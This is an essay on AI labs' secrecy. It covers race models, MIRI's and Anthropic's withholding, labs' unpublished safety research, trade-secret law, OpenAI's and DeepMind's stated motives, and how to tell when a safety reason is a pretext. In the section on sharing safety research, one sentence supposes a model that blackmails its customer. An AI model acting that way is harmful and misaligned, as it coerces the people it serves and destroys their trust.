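In both cases, it is safest for teams to know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. But when skill matters little and enmity between teams is moderate, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

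"Information" in this model means knowledge of how capable the teams are, not how they became capable. The result therefore supports hiding test scores more directly than hiding training methods. The Transparency Index found that AI companies tend to disclose more about their test scores than about their training methods.

Other parts of the model do support keeping methods unpublished. Publication could bring more teams into the race, and with five teams instead of two, the 0% risk in the table rises to 60%. Publication could also shrink the leader's advantage. If every team knows its position relative to the others and enmity is at its maximum, cutting the lead from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the risk from 20% to 60%. However, Armstrong and colleagues also suggest sharing discoveries to reduce enmity. If sharing halved both the lead and the enmity, the risk would stay at 20%.

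*Racing to Ruin* (2026) observes that questions of monitoring and coordination over time do not arise in this model, because the teams choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other. These questions do arise in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms that keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when that risk is low, but when it is high they can hold back out of self-interest, without a government forcing them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

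In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy about capabilities makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to break an informal truce. This model is more useful if labs might agree to slow down, while the older model fits labs that will race regardless. By September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies had publicly supported slowing down, which makes hidden progress a more serious problem than it seemed in 2013.

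A careful lab's secrecy may also make its rivals more reckless by keeping them behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were losing a simulated race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, although players in a game risk much less than a company does.

### MIRI's secrecy without a product

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied how to make advanced AI safe, had nothing to sell when it adopted a policy of secrecy. In November 2018, its director, Nate Soares (2018), announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them.

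MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how to direct a powerful AI towards a chosen task. Soares compared the insights this work might produce to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic keeps track of the error in a calculation but doesn't make computers any faster, so an insight like it would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph, but it helped researchers discover methods that can, so publishing an insight like it might speed up AI development. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of insight it would have, so it favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

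Safety was only one of several reasons Soares gave, even though no product was involved. He also said that half-formed ideas would be of little use to outsiders, that explaining them took time, and that researchers reported thinking more freely when they knew that nothing would be shared.

MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit staff, raise money and get useful criticism. A company that hides a profitable method may find it easier to raise money, so MIRI's secrecy is better evidence of sincere fear than a company's would be. It is not evidence that the fear was justified, because outsiders couldn't examine the research.

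Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed MIRI's secrecy policy because it would provide data on the effects of secrecy, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). OpenAI had written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. MIRI later turned towards policy and outreach, which readers discussed in comments on its *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*. Outsiders cannot tell whether MIRI's years of secrecy prevented any harm.

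### Anthropic's secrecy with a product

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capability research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It also said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. Albergotti reported a competitive reason a year later, but the wording is the reporter's, and Anthropic may have put it differently.

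A lab may withhold research both to avoid speeding up AI development and to stay ahead of its rivals, but the two reasons have different implications for products. A lab that doesn't want to speed up the field should also hesitate to release a leading model, because the release shows rivals what is possible, gives them outputs to copy and attracts investment. A lab that wants to stay ahead should sell the model but keep its methods secret. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 fits the safety reason, but selling frontier models while withholding the methods fits the competitive reason at least as well.

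Anthropic still keeps some capability research secret. It let rivals see much of what Mythos Preview had achieved, but not how it had trained the model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic's broader strategy as a "race to the top", in which the company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt and sets an example that pressures them to match it. He says this works better if Anthropic is in the lead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". By this account, Anthropic accepts some acceleration in exchange for influence, and withholding its methods can offset only part of that acceleration.

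Critics doubt that Anthropic would use a lead to slow down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic called for a slower race while it was winning and preparing to sell shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's filing for that sale to mean that it won't slow down alone and will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month's lead to use for safety when it matters most.

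The best evidence on the other side is that Anthropic has delayed a product. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that on 30 November 2026 the company postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections, and that Amodei said it might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. This is much better evidence than unpublished research that Anthropic will give up something for safety, because postponing a product costs sales, while leaving a paper unpublished may cost a company nothing.

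A lab that sells frontier models can credibly claim that it speeds up AI development less by withholding its methods than it would by publishing them. To claim that it slows development overall, it would have to show that its secrecy and influence slow development more than its products speed it up, which Anthropic has not done.

### Do labs hoard safety research?

If labs withhold capability research so that safety can keep up, they should normally publish their safety research. Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much about other work. He adds that outsiders may be especially useful in safety research, because a system's safety is harder to test than its abilities, so developers can more easily deceive themselves about it.

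*On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum essay, argues that labs may hoard some safety research for commercial gain. A lab might want a reputation as the only safe one, or a head start in complying with stricter laws. It might also hide a technique that works but costs too much to use, since publishing it would lead people to ask why the lab doesn't use it in its own models.

The evidence comes mostly from current and former employees. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Steven Adler, another former employee, reported resistance to publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks. An unnamed former policy researcher found it much harder to publish research that raised a problem without offering a solution. But Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company published most of its work relevant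 to extreme risks, though he said his experience might not be typical.

French-Owen and Gao may both be right, since French-Owen was describing a large body of practical work on problems such as hate speech and abuse, while Gao was describing a smaller field that studies threats to humanity. Google DeepMind's embargo on some papers suggests that commercial review can delay publication, but it doesn't show how much safety research is delayed. At Anthropic, one researcher said staff were generally free to publish, though teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

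These accounts are good evidence that labs keep some safety research private, but weak evidence of their reasons. The essay itself suggests that most of this withholding may have innocent explanations. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a team could spend on the next model, and small engineering improvements earn little credit as research even when they add up to a safer product.

Some safety research also makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Its inventors meant it to help make AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell, which helped fund the AI race. A lab could reasonably hesitate before publishing a similar technique. This concern doesn't explain the resistance Adler described, because a paper that only warns of a danger gives competitors much less to use.

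There is also an economic argument that labs should want to share safety research. If one lab's model fails at a task, the customer can switch to a competitor. If the model blackmails the customer, the customer may stop trusting AI altogether, and every lab loses sales. Each lab therefore gains when its rivals' models are safer. But each will also spend too little on safety, because much of the benefit goes to others.

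This argument works best for rare and serious failures, which customers can't easily use to compare products. But customers can see the results of much everyday safety work. A model that refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones is a better product, so a lab has good reason to keep the technique behind it secret. Makers of self-driving cars already seem to think this way. In a 2025 interview study cited in the forum essay, people in the industry described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and companies were reluctant to share crash data.

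Even when a lab benefits from sharing, it can share with its competitors and not with the public. Those competitors can then fix their models without journalists or regulators reading about the problem. In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The published description of the agreement does not mention sharing techniques for making models safer.

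## Commercial secrecy and the motives labs have stated

American and European law protect commercial secrets, so AI companies don't need a safety reason to keep research secret. Senior people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have sometimes said openly that they withheld research because of competition.

### What a lab gains and loses

A secret method gives a lab a lead until its rivals discover the method or obtain it some other way. Suppose a lab spends $50 million to find a method that saves $60 million on a large training run. If it keeps the method secret and does one such run, it comes out $10 million ahead and its rivals gain nothing. If it publishes, it is still $10 million ahead, but each rival saves $60 million on its own run without paying for the research, so the lab would have done better to wait for someone else to publish.

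Knowledge that others lack is also useful in negotiations. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a September 2016 message in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk, his OpenAI co-founder, that Microsoft was offering $60 million of computing power for $10 million and OpenAI's advice on what to put in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft would have had less reason to bargain for that advice if OpenAI had published it.

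Investors value a lead that competitors can't copy. DeepMind tightened its publication rules while investors were pressing Google to catch up with OpenAI, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

Secrecy can make it harder for a lab to recruit researchers, because they build their reputations by publishing papers. In 2022 DeepMind accounted for 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to figures in Sifted. Researchers whose best results stay secret get no credit for them outside the company and can't show them to a future employer. The lab also gives up the chance for outsiders to find mistakes in its work.

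The lead that secrecy gives a lab may also be short. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that people at top labs commonly say secrecy hardly affects progress, because staff change companies so quickly that the research might as well be public. If they are right, secrecy holds back rich competitors less than it does universities, which can't afford to hire the same people.

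### Trade secrets in US and EU law

Under US federal law, almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions (United States Code, *§1839. Definitions*, 2021). The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

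The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets three similar conditions. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Neither definition requires the information to be dangerous. In Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, lawyers conclude that frontier models' weights and training methods "comfortably satisfy" the American test.

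The definitions also encourage companies to keep methods secret by default. A published method can't become a trade secret again, so when a company doesn't yet know what a method is worth, the cautious choice is to withhold it.

Trade secret law forbids theft, bribery and breaches of confidence, but it lets anyone discover the same thing independently or work it out by studying a product. European Union law also excludes from protection the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work. An employer may therefore struggle to stop a rival from benefiting by hiring away its engineers. In June 2026 a judge dismissed a suit in which xAI, Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of stealing its secrets through a former xAI engineer. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced him to take them (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by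 Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026).

### Why secrecy suits AI methods better than patents

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the invention. The table compares patents and trade secrets under US law, using *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* and the law professor Camilla Hrdy's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025).

| | Patent | Trade secret |
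|---|---|---|
| How hard it is to qualify | Hard | Easy |
| Effect of publication | Publication is compulsory, sometimes within 18 months | Publication ends the protection |
| How long it lasts | 20 years | As long as the secret does |
| If someone else makes the same discovery | The owner can stop them from using it | They can use it freely |
| Human inventor | Required | Not required |

Hrdy thinks the usual considerations favour secrecy for at least some algorithms, code, training data, architectures and weights, mainly because they are easy to keep secret. A lab trains its models on its own computers, and customers see only what the finished model produces. A patent on a training method would also be hard to enforce, because the patent's owner might never find out that a rival was using the method in its own data centre.

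American courts have made patents less attractive as well. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (April 2025), an appeals court held that a company can't patent the use of existing machine-learning models on a new kind of data unless it discloses an improvement to the models. Lerner, Ozdamar and colleagues (2025), in *Federal Circuit Opinion on Patent Eligibility of Machine Learning Applications*, expected the ruling to make businesses consider secrecy more often. The rule that an inventor must be human also matters more as models make more discoveries themselves.

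A company that sells access to a model lets the public study it. In 2023 Hrdy asked a panel of trade secret specialists whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT, and several of them laughed. She has since written for Rutgers that partial reverse engineering now seems clearly possible. Companies try to forbid it in their terms of use. According to a Rutgers summary of her work, Hrdy argues that these terms can't turn lawful reverse engineering into theft of a trade secret, because federal law permits reverse engineering. If she is right, a company can't rely on the courts to protect what its product reveals, and has a commercial reason to reveal less, for example by hiding a model's reasoning.

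### The case for commercial secrecy

The European Union protects trade secrets on the grounds that companies do research to earn a return, and that openness doesn't always let them earn one. The US Supreme Court has reasoned similarly that trade secret law encourages invention in areas patents don't cover. In the example of the $50 million method, a lab that expected every discovery to become public would have little reason to be the first to develop it. Trade secrets also harm competition less than patents do, since rivals remain free to discover the same method themselves.

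This argument works better for training methods than for bad test results, because a lab may need the prospect of profit to invent a method but not to discover that its model gives dangerous advice. The European directive does not override laws that require companies to disclose information, even trade secrets, and it protects whistleblowers who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Commercial secrecy is therefore a legitimate default, but lawmakers can still decide that the public needs a particular fact more than the company needs to hide it.

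A company's decision to withhold research is easier to challenge when the company admits it is protecting its profits. Researchers can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement, lawmakers can compare the company's loss from publication with the public's gain, and everyone can expect the details once the method is out of date. If the company says that publication would be dangerous, these responses seem reckless, even when the real objection is commercial.

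### What OpenAI's founders wrote

OpenAI's founders discussed withholding research before they had anything to sell. In a November 2015 email, Altman said he planned for the organization's bylaws to require board approval before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI (2024) published the email while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk. OpenAI was being set up as a nonprofit, so the plan is good evidence of a sincere concern.

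The founders also thought about how their public statements would help them hire. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wanted the launch announcement to appeal to the researchers they hoped to recruit. Musk said, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded an email from someone who thought that giving AI research away might make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the worry in his reply. AI might start to improve very suddenly, and a safe system might be harder to build than an unsafe one. If OpenAI had published everything, an unscrupulous person with enough computers could easily build an unsafe system.

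Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. The "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, Sutskever wrote, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

The email supports OpenAI's claim that it had a safety reason for secrecy long before it had a product. But the only reason Sutskever gave for openness was that it helped with hiring. OpenAI's later secrecy therefore doesn't prove that it abandoned its ideals for self-interest, because self-interest was already part of the case for openness.

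OpenAI was less frank in public. In March 2016 a fact-checker for *Wired* asked whether it was giving away all of its research. Brockman wrote in a draft answer that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, but he did not mention recruitment.

By January 2018 the founders had also heard a competitive argument for secrecy. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, told Musk that OpenAI couldn't raise enough money to compete seriously with Google. He said that by continuing to publish, OpenAI might be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and use it on a larger scale. Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever and Brockman. Two months later, OpenAI's draft charter gave only safety and security as reasons to expect less publishing.

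The charter's silence about competition is suspicious, but it is weak evidence of a hidden motive. Karpathy no longer worked at OpenAI, and the collection contains no reply to his point about publishing. Safety and commercial motives were also hard to separate. Musk had written in 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind, which Google owned, won the race. Anyone who believed that could see keeping research from Google as a safety measure.

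*OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reports that OpenAI released the 2016 exchange in March 2024 to answer Musk's claim that it had betrayed its mission. OpenAI chose emails that helped its case, although court filings later added others. A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The dispute was over OpenAI's departure from its original purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle why the company withheld any particular result. Musk's interest in openness also had limits, since xAI tied for the lowest score in the 2025 Transparency Index.

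### GPT-4's missing details

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report gave competition and safety as the reasons for leaving out technical details, without ranking them. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe...’*, that the main reason was that "it is simply a competitive environment", and that OpenAI did not want rivals to copy its achievement quickly. He expected safety to become an important reason later, when models could easily be very harmful.

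Sutskever's answer is strong evidence that competition was the main reason for this decision. He was in a position to know, and he gave the less flattering reason even though the company had already published a more flattering one. His answer also fits what he wrote in 2016, when he expected safety to justify secrecy as AI became more powerful. In 2023 he still thought safety was a weaker reason for secrecy than competition, but OpenAI had stopped sharing the details anyway.

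Competition also explains more of the omissions than safety does. Kahn reports that OpenAI would not reveal GPT-4's size, its exact training data, the number of chips it needed or its carbon footprint. Publishing the carbon footprint would not enable misuse, but a rival could use it to estimate how much computing power the model had required.

OpenAI named competition as a motive in the report, and again in 2024 when it explained why it was hiding o1's reasoning. But the report listed competition and safety without ranking them, so readers could assume that safety had mattered more than OpenAI's chief scientist thought it did.

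### DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals, and some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI had to wait six months.

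The scientists also described papers that DeepMind had held back entirely. Some compared Gemini unfavourably with its competitors. Others revealed weaknesses in rival systems, and DeepMind blocked them to avoid seeming hostile, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* lists OpenAI's models among the systems studied. A delay could have given OpenAI time to fix the weaknesses, but under coordinated disclosure the findings are published afterwards. Safety is an even weaker reason to suppress an unflattering comparison, which helps customers choose a product but is of very little use to attackers.

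Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* recounts that one current researcher could not imagine DeepMind publishing the transformer paper today. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the startup Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would release a project like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily as before. Her example is less convincing because the reported embargo covered generative AI.

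DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. According to ITdaily, the company also acknowledged a change of policy. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive at the time, confirmed the commercial motive on the record in January 2026. He told Albergotti that companies couldn't share some research as openly because of "so much commercial pressure". He called this a shame but understandable, and said it might be good for AI to progress more slowly. Secrecy adopted for profit may therefore benefit safety even when safety isn't the reason for it.

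The details of the embargo come only from the scientists' anonymous accounts. But seven people described the change, the company accepted that its policy had changed, and its chief executive later gave the same general reason for the change.

One researcher told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish was a "career killer", and ITdaily reports that the restrictions led some people to leave. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis by the data company Zeki, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about twelve people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 it accounted for 49% of research and advanced-engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but three years later its share was only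 18.6%.

Zeki's founder noted that DeepMind's position worsened as it tightened its publication rules. But staff gave Nolan other causes, including rivals' pay offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Where the departing researchers went also suggests that secrecy was not the main cause. A quarter of those who left in the past year joined Anthropic, which also withholds capability research and hired 22 people for every one it lost in 2025. Publication rules probably drove away some researchers who wanted an academic career, but many others seem willing to accept secrecy for the right employer.

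### How far these admissions reach

Sutskever's interview explains GPT-4's missing details, and the accounts from DeepMind explain its rules for certain papers. Neither explains why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, why labs withheld their cryptography findings or why companies conceal their training data, because different people made those decisions about different kinds of information. Sutskever also predicted that safety would matter more as models improved, and by September 2026 OpenAI had a model that it rated Critical for cybersecurity, so his 2023 answer is a poor reason to dismiss the company's later warnings.

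It would be just as wrong to trust a company more because it hasn't publicly admitted a commercial motive. The public has OpenAI's early emails because its founders fell out and went to court, and it learned of DeepMind's embargo because scientists spoke to a newspaper. A lab with loyal staff and no lawsuits could have made the same decisions for the same reasons without those reasons becoming public.

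## What makes a safety reason a pretext

To call a company's safety reason a pretext, outsiders have to make a claim about what the company would have done if it had seen no danger. Companies rarely tell them as directly as OpenAI's chief scientist did about GPT-4 that competition mattered more than safety.

A safety reason is a *pretext* if the firm would have withheld the result even if it had believed publication was harmless. The definition depends on what the firm believed, not on whether the danger was real. If a firm sees no danger in a paper but hides it to protect a product, its public claim that attackers could use the paper is a pretext, even if attackers later find a use for it.

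### Mixed motives

A firm has mixed motives when two or more reasons, such as safety and profit, favour the same decision. Suppose a lab would gain $10 million by publishing a result, through easier hiring and help from outside researchers. It withholds the result if its reasons for secrecy are together worth more than that to it. The table shows four labs that all withhold the result, and what each would have done without one of its reasons. The first column gives the most each lab would pay to prevent the harm it expects.

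| Value the lab puts on safety | Profit from secrecy | If it believed the result harmless | If secrecy earned it nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | $2 million | Publishes | Withholds |
| $2 million | $15 million | Withholds | Publishes |
| $6 million | $6 million | Publishes | Publishes |
| $15 million | $15 million | Withholds | Withholds |

The lab in the top row withheld its result because of safety, and the lab in the second row did so because of profit. The lab with $6 million on each side would not have withheld its result for either reason alone. If it mentions only safety, it misleads the public, but safety is not a pretext, because the lab would have published the result if it had been harmless.

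The counterfactual test gives the wrong answer in the bottom row. This lab would have withheld a harmless result, so by the definition its safety reason is a pretext. But it would also have withheld the dangerous result even if secrecy had earned it nothing. The same problem arises with a gate that has two padlocks. If either padlock were missing, the gate would still be locked, so the test implies that neither one keeps anyone out.

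It is fairer to imagine removing each motive in turn and ask whether the lab would still have withheld the result. By this test, the word "pretext" fits only the lab in the second row, which would have withheld even a harmless result for profit but would not have withheld a dangerous one for safety alone.

### Mistakes and motivated reasoning

A firm can also be sincere but wrong about a danger, as OpenAI probably was with GPT-2. Critics can answer a sincere mistake with evidence, but evidence won't change a decision that was never based on the danger.

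Motivated reasoning is harder to classify. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can find arguments that seem reasonable to them. Such arguments are easy to find when nobody knows how much a publication would help attackers. Staff may honestly believe in a danger partly because the belief benefits their company.

An experiment that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues published in 1995 shows how this can happen. Pairs of people read the same file from a real lawsuit and predicted what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. Those playing the injured party predicted larger awards than those playing the defendant. The gap was much smaller when people learned their side only after reading the file.

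A company whose staff reason this way passes the counterfactual test, because it would have published if it had believed the result harmless. The test should instead be whether the staff would have judged the evidence the same way if secrecy had cost the company money. The experiment also suggests that having people estimate the danger before they learn what the result is worth would partly remedy the problem.

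### When people in one firm disagree

A company's motive depends on how it combines the views of its staff. Suppose five managers vote on whether to publish a paper. One fears misuse, three want to protect a product and one wants to publish, so they vote four to one to keep it secret. The manager who fears misuse then writes the public explanation and sincerely believes it. But if the danger disappeared, that manager would vote to publish, and the paper would still stay secret by three votes to two.

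Suppose five managers vote on whether to withhold a paper. Two want secrecy to protect the product, one wants it for fear of misuse, and two want to publish. The fear of misuse decides the vote. If three managers had wanted to protect the product, secrecy would have won without that fear. The company could give the same public explanation in both cases, so even an honest spokesperson's explanation is only weak evidence of why the company acted.

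### Does the motive matter if withholding is right?

There is a good argument that a lab's commercial motive doesn't matter when the danger is real. If a paper would help someone attack a hospital, the patients are safer if it stays unpublished, whatever the lab hoped to gain. Releasing it to punish the lab for selfishness would harm the wrong people. Society often relies on commercial motives to keep people safe, as when an airline maintains its aircraft partly because crashes are bad for business.

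This argument works for a single decision when someone outside the lab can check the danger. Usually nobody can, because the evidence is part of what the lab withholds, so outsiders have to decide how much to trust the lab. Suppose one in five of a lab's valuable results is dangerous. If the lab warns about 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly warns about 10% of the harmless ones, there is a 69% chance that a result it warns about is dangerous. If it gives the same warning about everything it wants to keep from rivals, the chance stays at 20%, and outsiders learn nothing from the warning.

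Motive also affects how much a lab withholds and for how long. A lab worried about attackers has reason to remove only the dangerous details, while one worried about competitors has reason to remove anything rivals could use. Once software makers have repaired a flaw, describing how a model found it may pose little danger, but the method may still be commercially valuable. A decision to withhold can therefore be right at first, whatever the motive, and wrong months later, but a lab that withheld for profit has little reason to reconsider it.

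A lab's bad motive for secrecy gives outsiders reason to discount its warnings and to ask when the secrecy will end, but it does not show that the lab should publish.

### How employment law handles hidden motives

American courts regularly have to decide whether an employer's stated reason was the real one. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), an aircraft maker had refused to rehire Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist. It cited his part in an illegal protest that blocked roads to its plant.

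The Supreme Court set out a procedure that lawyers call burden-shifting. The worker first presents facts that suggest discrimination, for example that he was qualified and that the employer kept looking for applicants after rejecting him. The employer must then give a lawful reason for the rejection. The worker can then try to prove that this reason is a pretext, perhaps by showing that the company rehired white workers who had done similar things.

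The Supreme Court held in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993) that an employer's false reason permits a finding of discrimination but does not require one, since the employer may have lied to hide something else. Similarly, an AI lab that gives a false safety reason may have been protecting its profits, but it may also have been hiding an embarrassing mistake.

*Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989) concerned a decision with mixed motives. Partners at an accounting firm had criticized Ann Hopkins for being harsh with staff, which was a lawful reason to delay her promotion, but one partner also advised her to dress and talk more femininely. The Supreme Court ruled that once she showed her sex had played a part in the decision, the firm could escape liability by proving it would have made the same decision anyway.

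Congress changed that rule in 1991. An employer now breaks the law if race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was a motivating factor in its decision. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway still loses the case, but the court can't order it to promote the worker or pay damages. For age discrimination, the Supreme Court requires workers to prove that the employer wouldn't have made the decision if not for their age (*Gross v. FBL Financial Services*, 2009).

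The 1991 rule is a useful model for judging secrecy because it separates the fault from the remedy, so critics can blame a lab for giving a misleading reason without demanding that it publish something dangerous.

In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a manager fired a technician, relying on accusations from supervisors who resented his service in the Army Reserve. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable even if the manager did not share their hostility. Similarly, a lab's chief executive could honestly decide to withhold research because of a danger estimate that a product team had inflated.

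### The citizenship question

The U.S. Supreme Court found a pretext in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. His only stated reason was that the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Government experts predicted that the question would leave about 6.5 million people uncounted, according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*.

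The case record included more than 12,000 pages of internal material. Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about the Voting Rights Act. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his own job to "find the best rationale". Ross's staff tried two other government offices before Ross contacted the Attorney General himself. The Justice Department then made its request in a letter, much of which Ross's staff had supplied.

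Five of the nine justices concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" because it did not explain the decision. They did not object to unstated reasons in themselves, since officials usually have some and a court may not reject a decision merely for that. This standard resembles the stricter test for AI labs, under which a lab with two sufficient reasons has not used a pretext.

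The Court sent the matter back for a better explanation but did not rule that the question itself was unlawful. The government dropped the question soon afterwards.

Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting on this point, warned that political opponents can easily produce accusations of pretext. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that judges had no authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons". Thomas's warning applies even more to AI, because critics usually accuse a company without seeing any of its internal documents.

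### United States v. Reynolds

A court can hardly detect a pretext if it refuses to examine the information being withheld. In October 1948, a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed near Waycross, Georgia. The crash killed nine men, including three civilian engineers whose widows sued the government and asked for the accident report.

The Air Force first cited its general rules on keeping such reports confidential. When a judge rejected that argument, it added that the aircraft had been on a highly secret mission. The judge offered to read the report in private, but the government refused, and the judge ruled for the widows.

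The Supreme Court reversed that result in 1953, also without reading the report. According to ABA Journal's *A State Secrets Doctrine Is Born on March 9, 1953*, the Court ruled 6–3 that the government could claim the privilege without revealing "the very thing the privilege is designed to protect". The widows then settled for $170,000.

The Air Force declassified the report in 1996. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court Rejects Fraud Claim in 1953 State Secrets Ruling*, the report revealed little about the mission but showed that negligence by mechanics, the crew and the base commander had caused the crash. The families accused the government of defrauding the courts. In 2005 an appeals court rejected the claim because it found an "obviously reasonable" way to read the Air Force's statements as true. The court thought that releasing the report at the time could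 have given away secret information about the equipment and the mission.

The families had to prove fraud, and FindLaw's *Herring v. US* (2005) summarizes the outcome as a failure to show perjury. Proving perjury is much harder than showing that secrecy was not the real motive. The Air Force's statements could have been true even if its main concern was to avoid blame and damages.

The Air Force raised the secret mission only after its first argument had failed, which is somewhat suspicious. But lawyers often add arguments as a case proceeds, and the equipment really was secret. The refusal to let a judge read the report is more troubling. If the report contained so little about the mission, the Air Force could probably have removed the sensitive passages and still told the widows what caused the crash. The case shows how an agency can use a real secret to withhold information that is merely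 embarrassing, though it doesn't prove that the secrecy claim was a pretext.

### AlphaFold 3: who gave which reason

AlphaFold 3 is an AI model that predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. It is a useful test case because several people explained the restrictions on it. The paper appeared in *Nature* on 8 May 2024, with authors from Google DeepMind and its commercial sister company, Isomorphic Labs. Demis Hassabis ran both companies. Isomorphic was already using the model to look for drugs and had partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis, according to *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes* (Kahn, 2024).

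DeepMind had published the code of AlphaFold 2, but when it announced AlphaFold 3 it published only pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms that a programmer has to turn into working software. Other scientists could use the model through a website, but only for non-commercial research and at first only ten times a day. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reports that the site accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so researchers could not test new drug candidates.

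The table sets out what each party said that month.

| Date in 2024 | Who | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Eight authors at DeepMind, including John Jumper and Pushmeet Kohli | The model "can be safely released" |
| May | Kohli, to a *Nature* reporter | DeepMind had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's business |
| 14 May | Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief | The journal considers biosecurity, among other factors, when deciding whether code must be available |
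| 22 May | *Nature*, in an editorial | Journals should work with companies so that they submit research for review |

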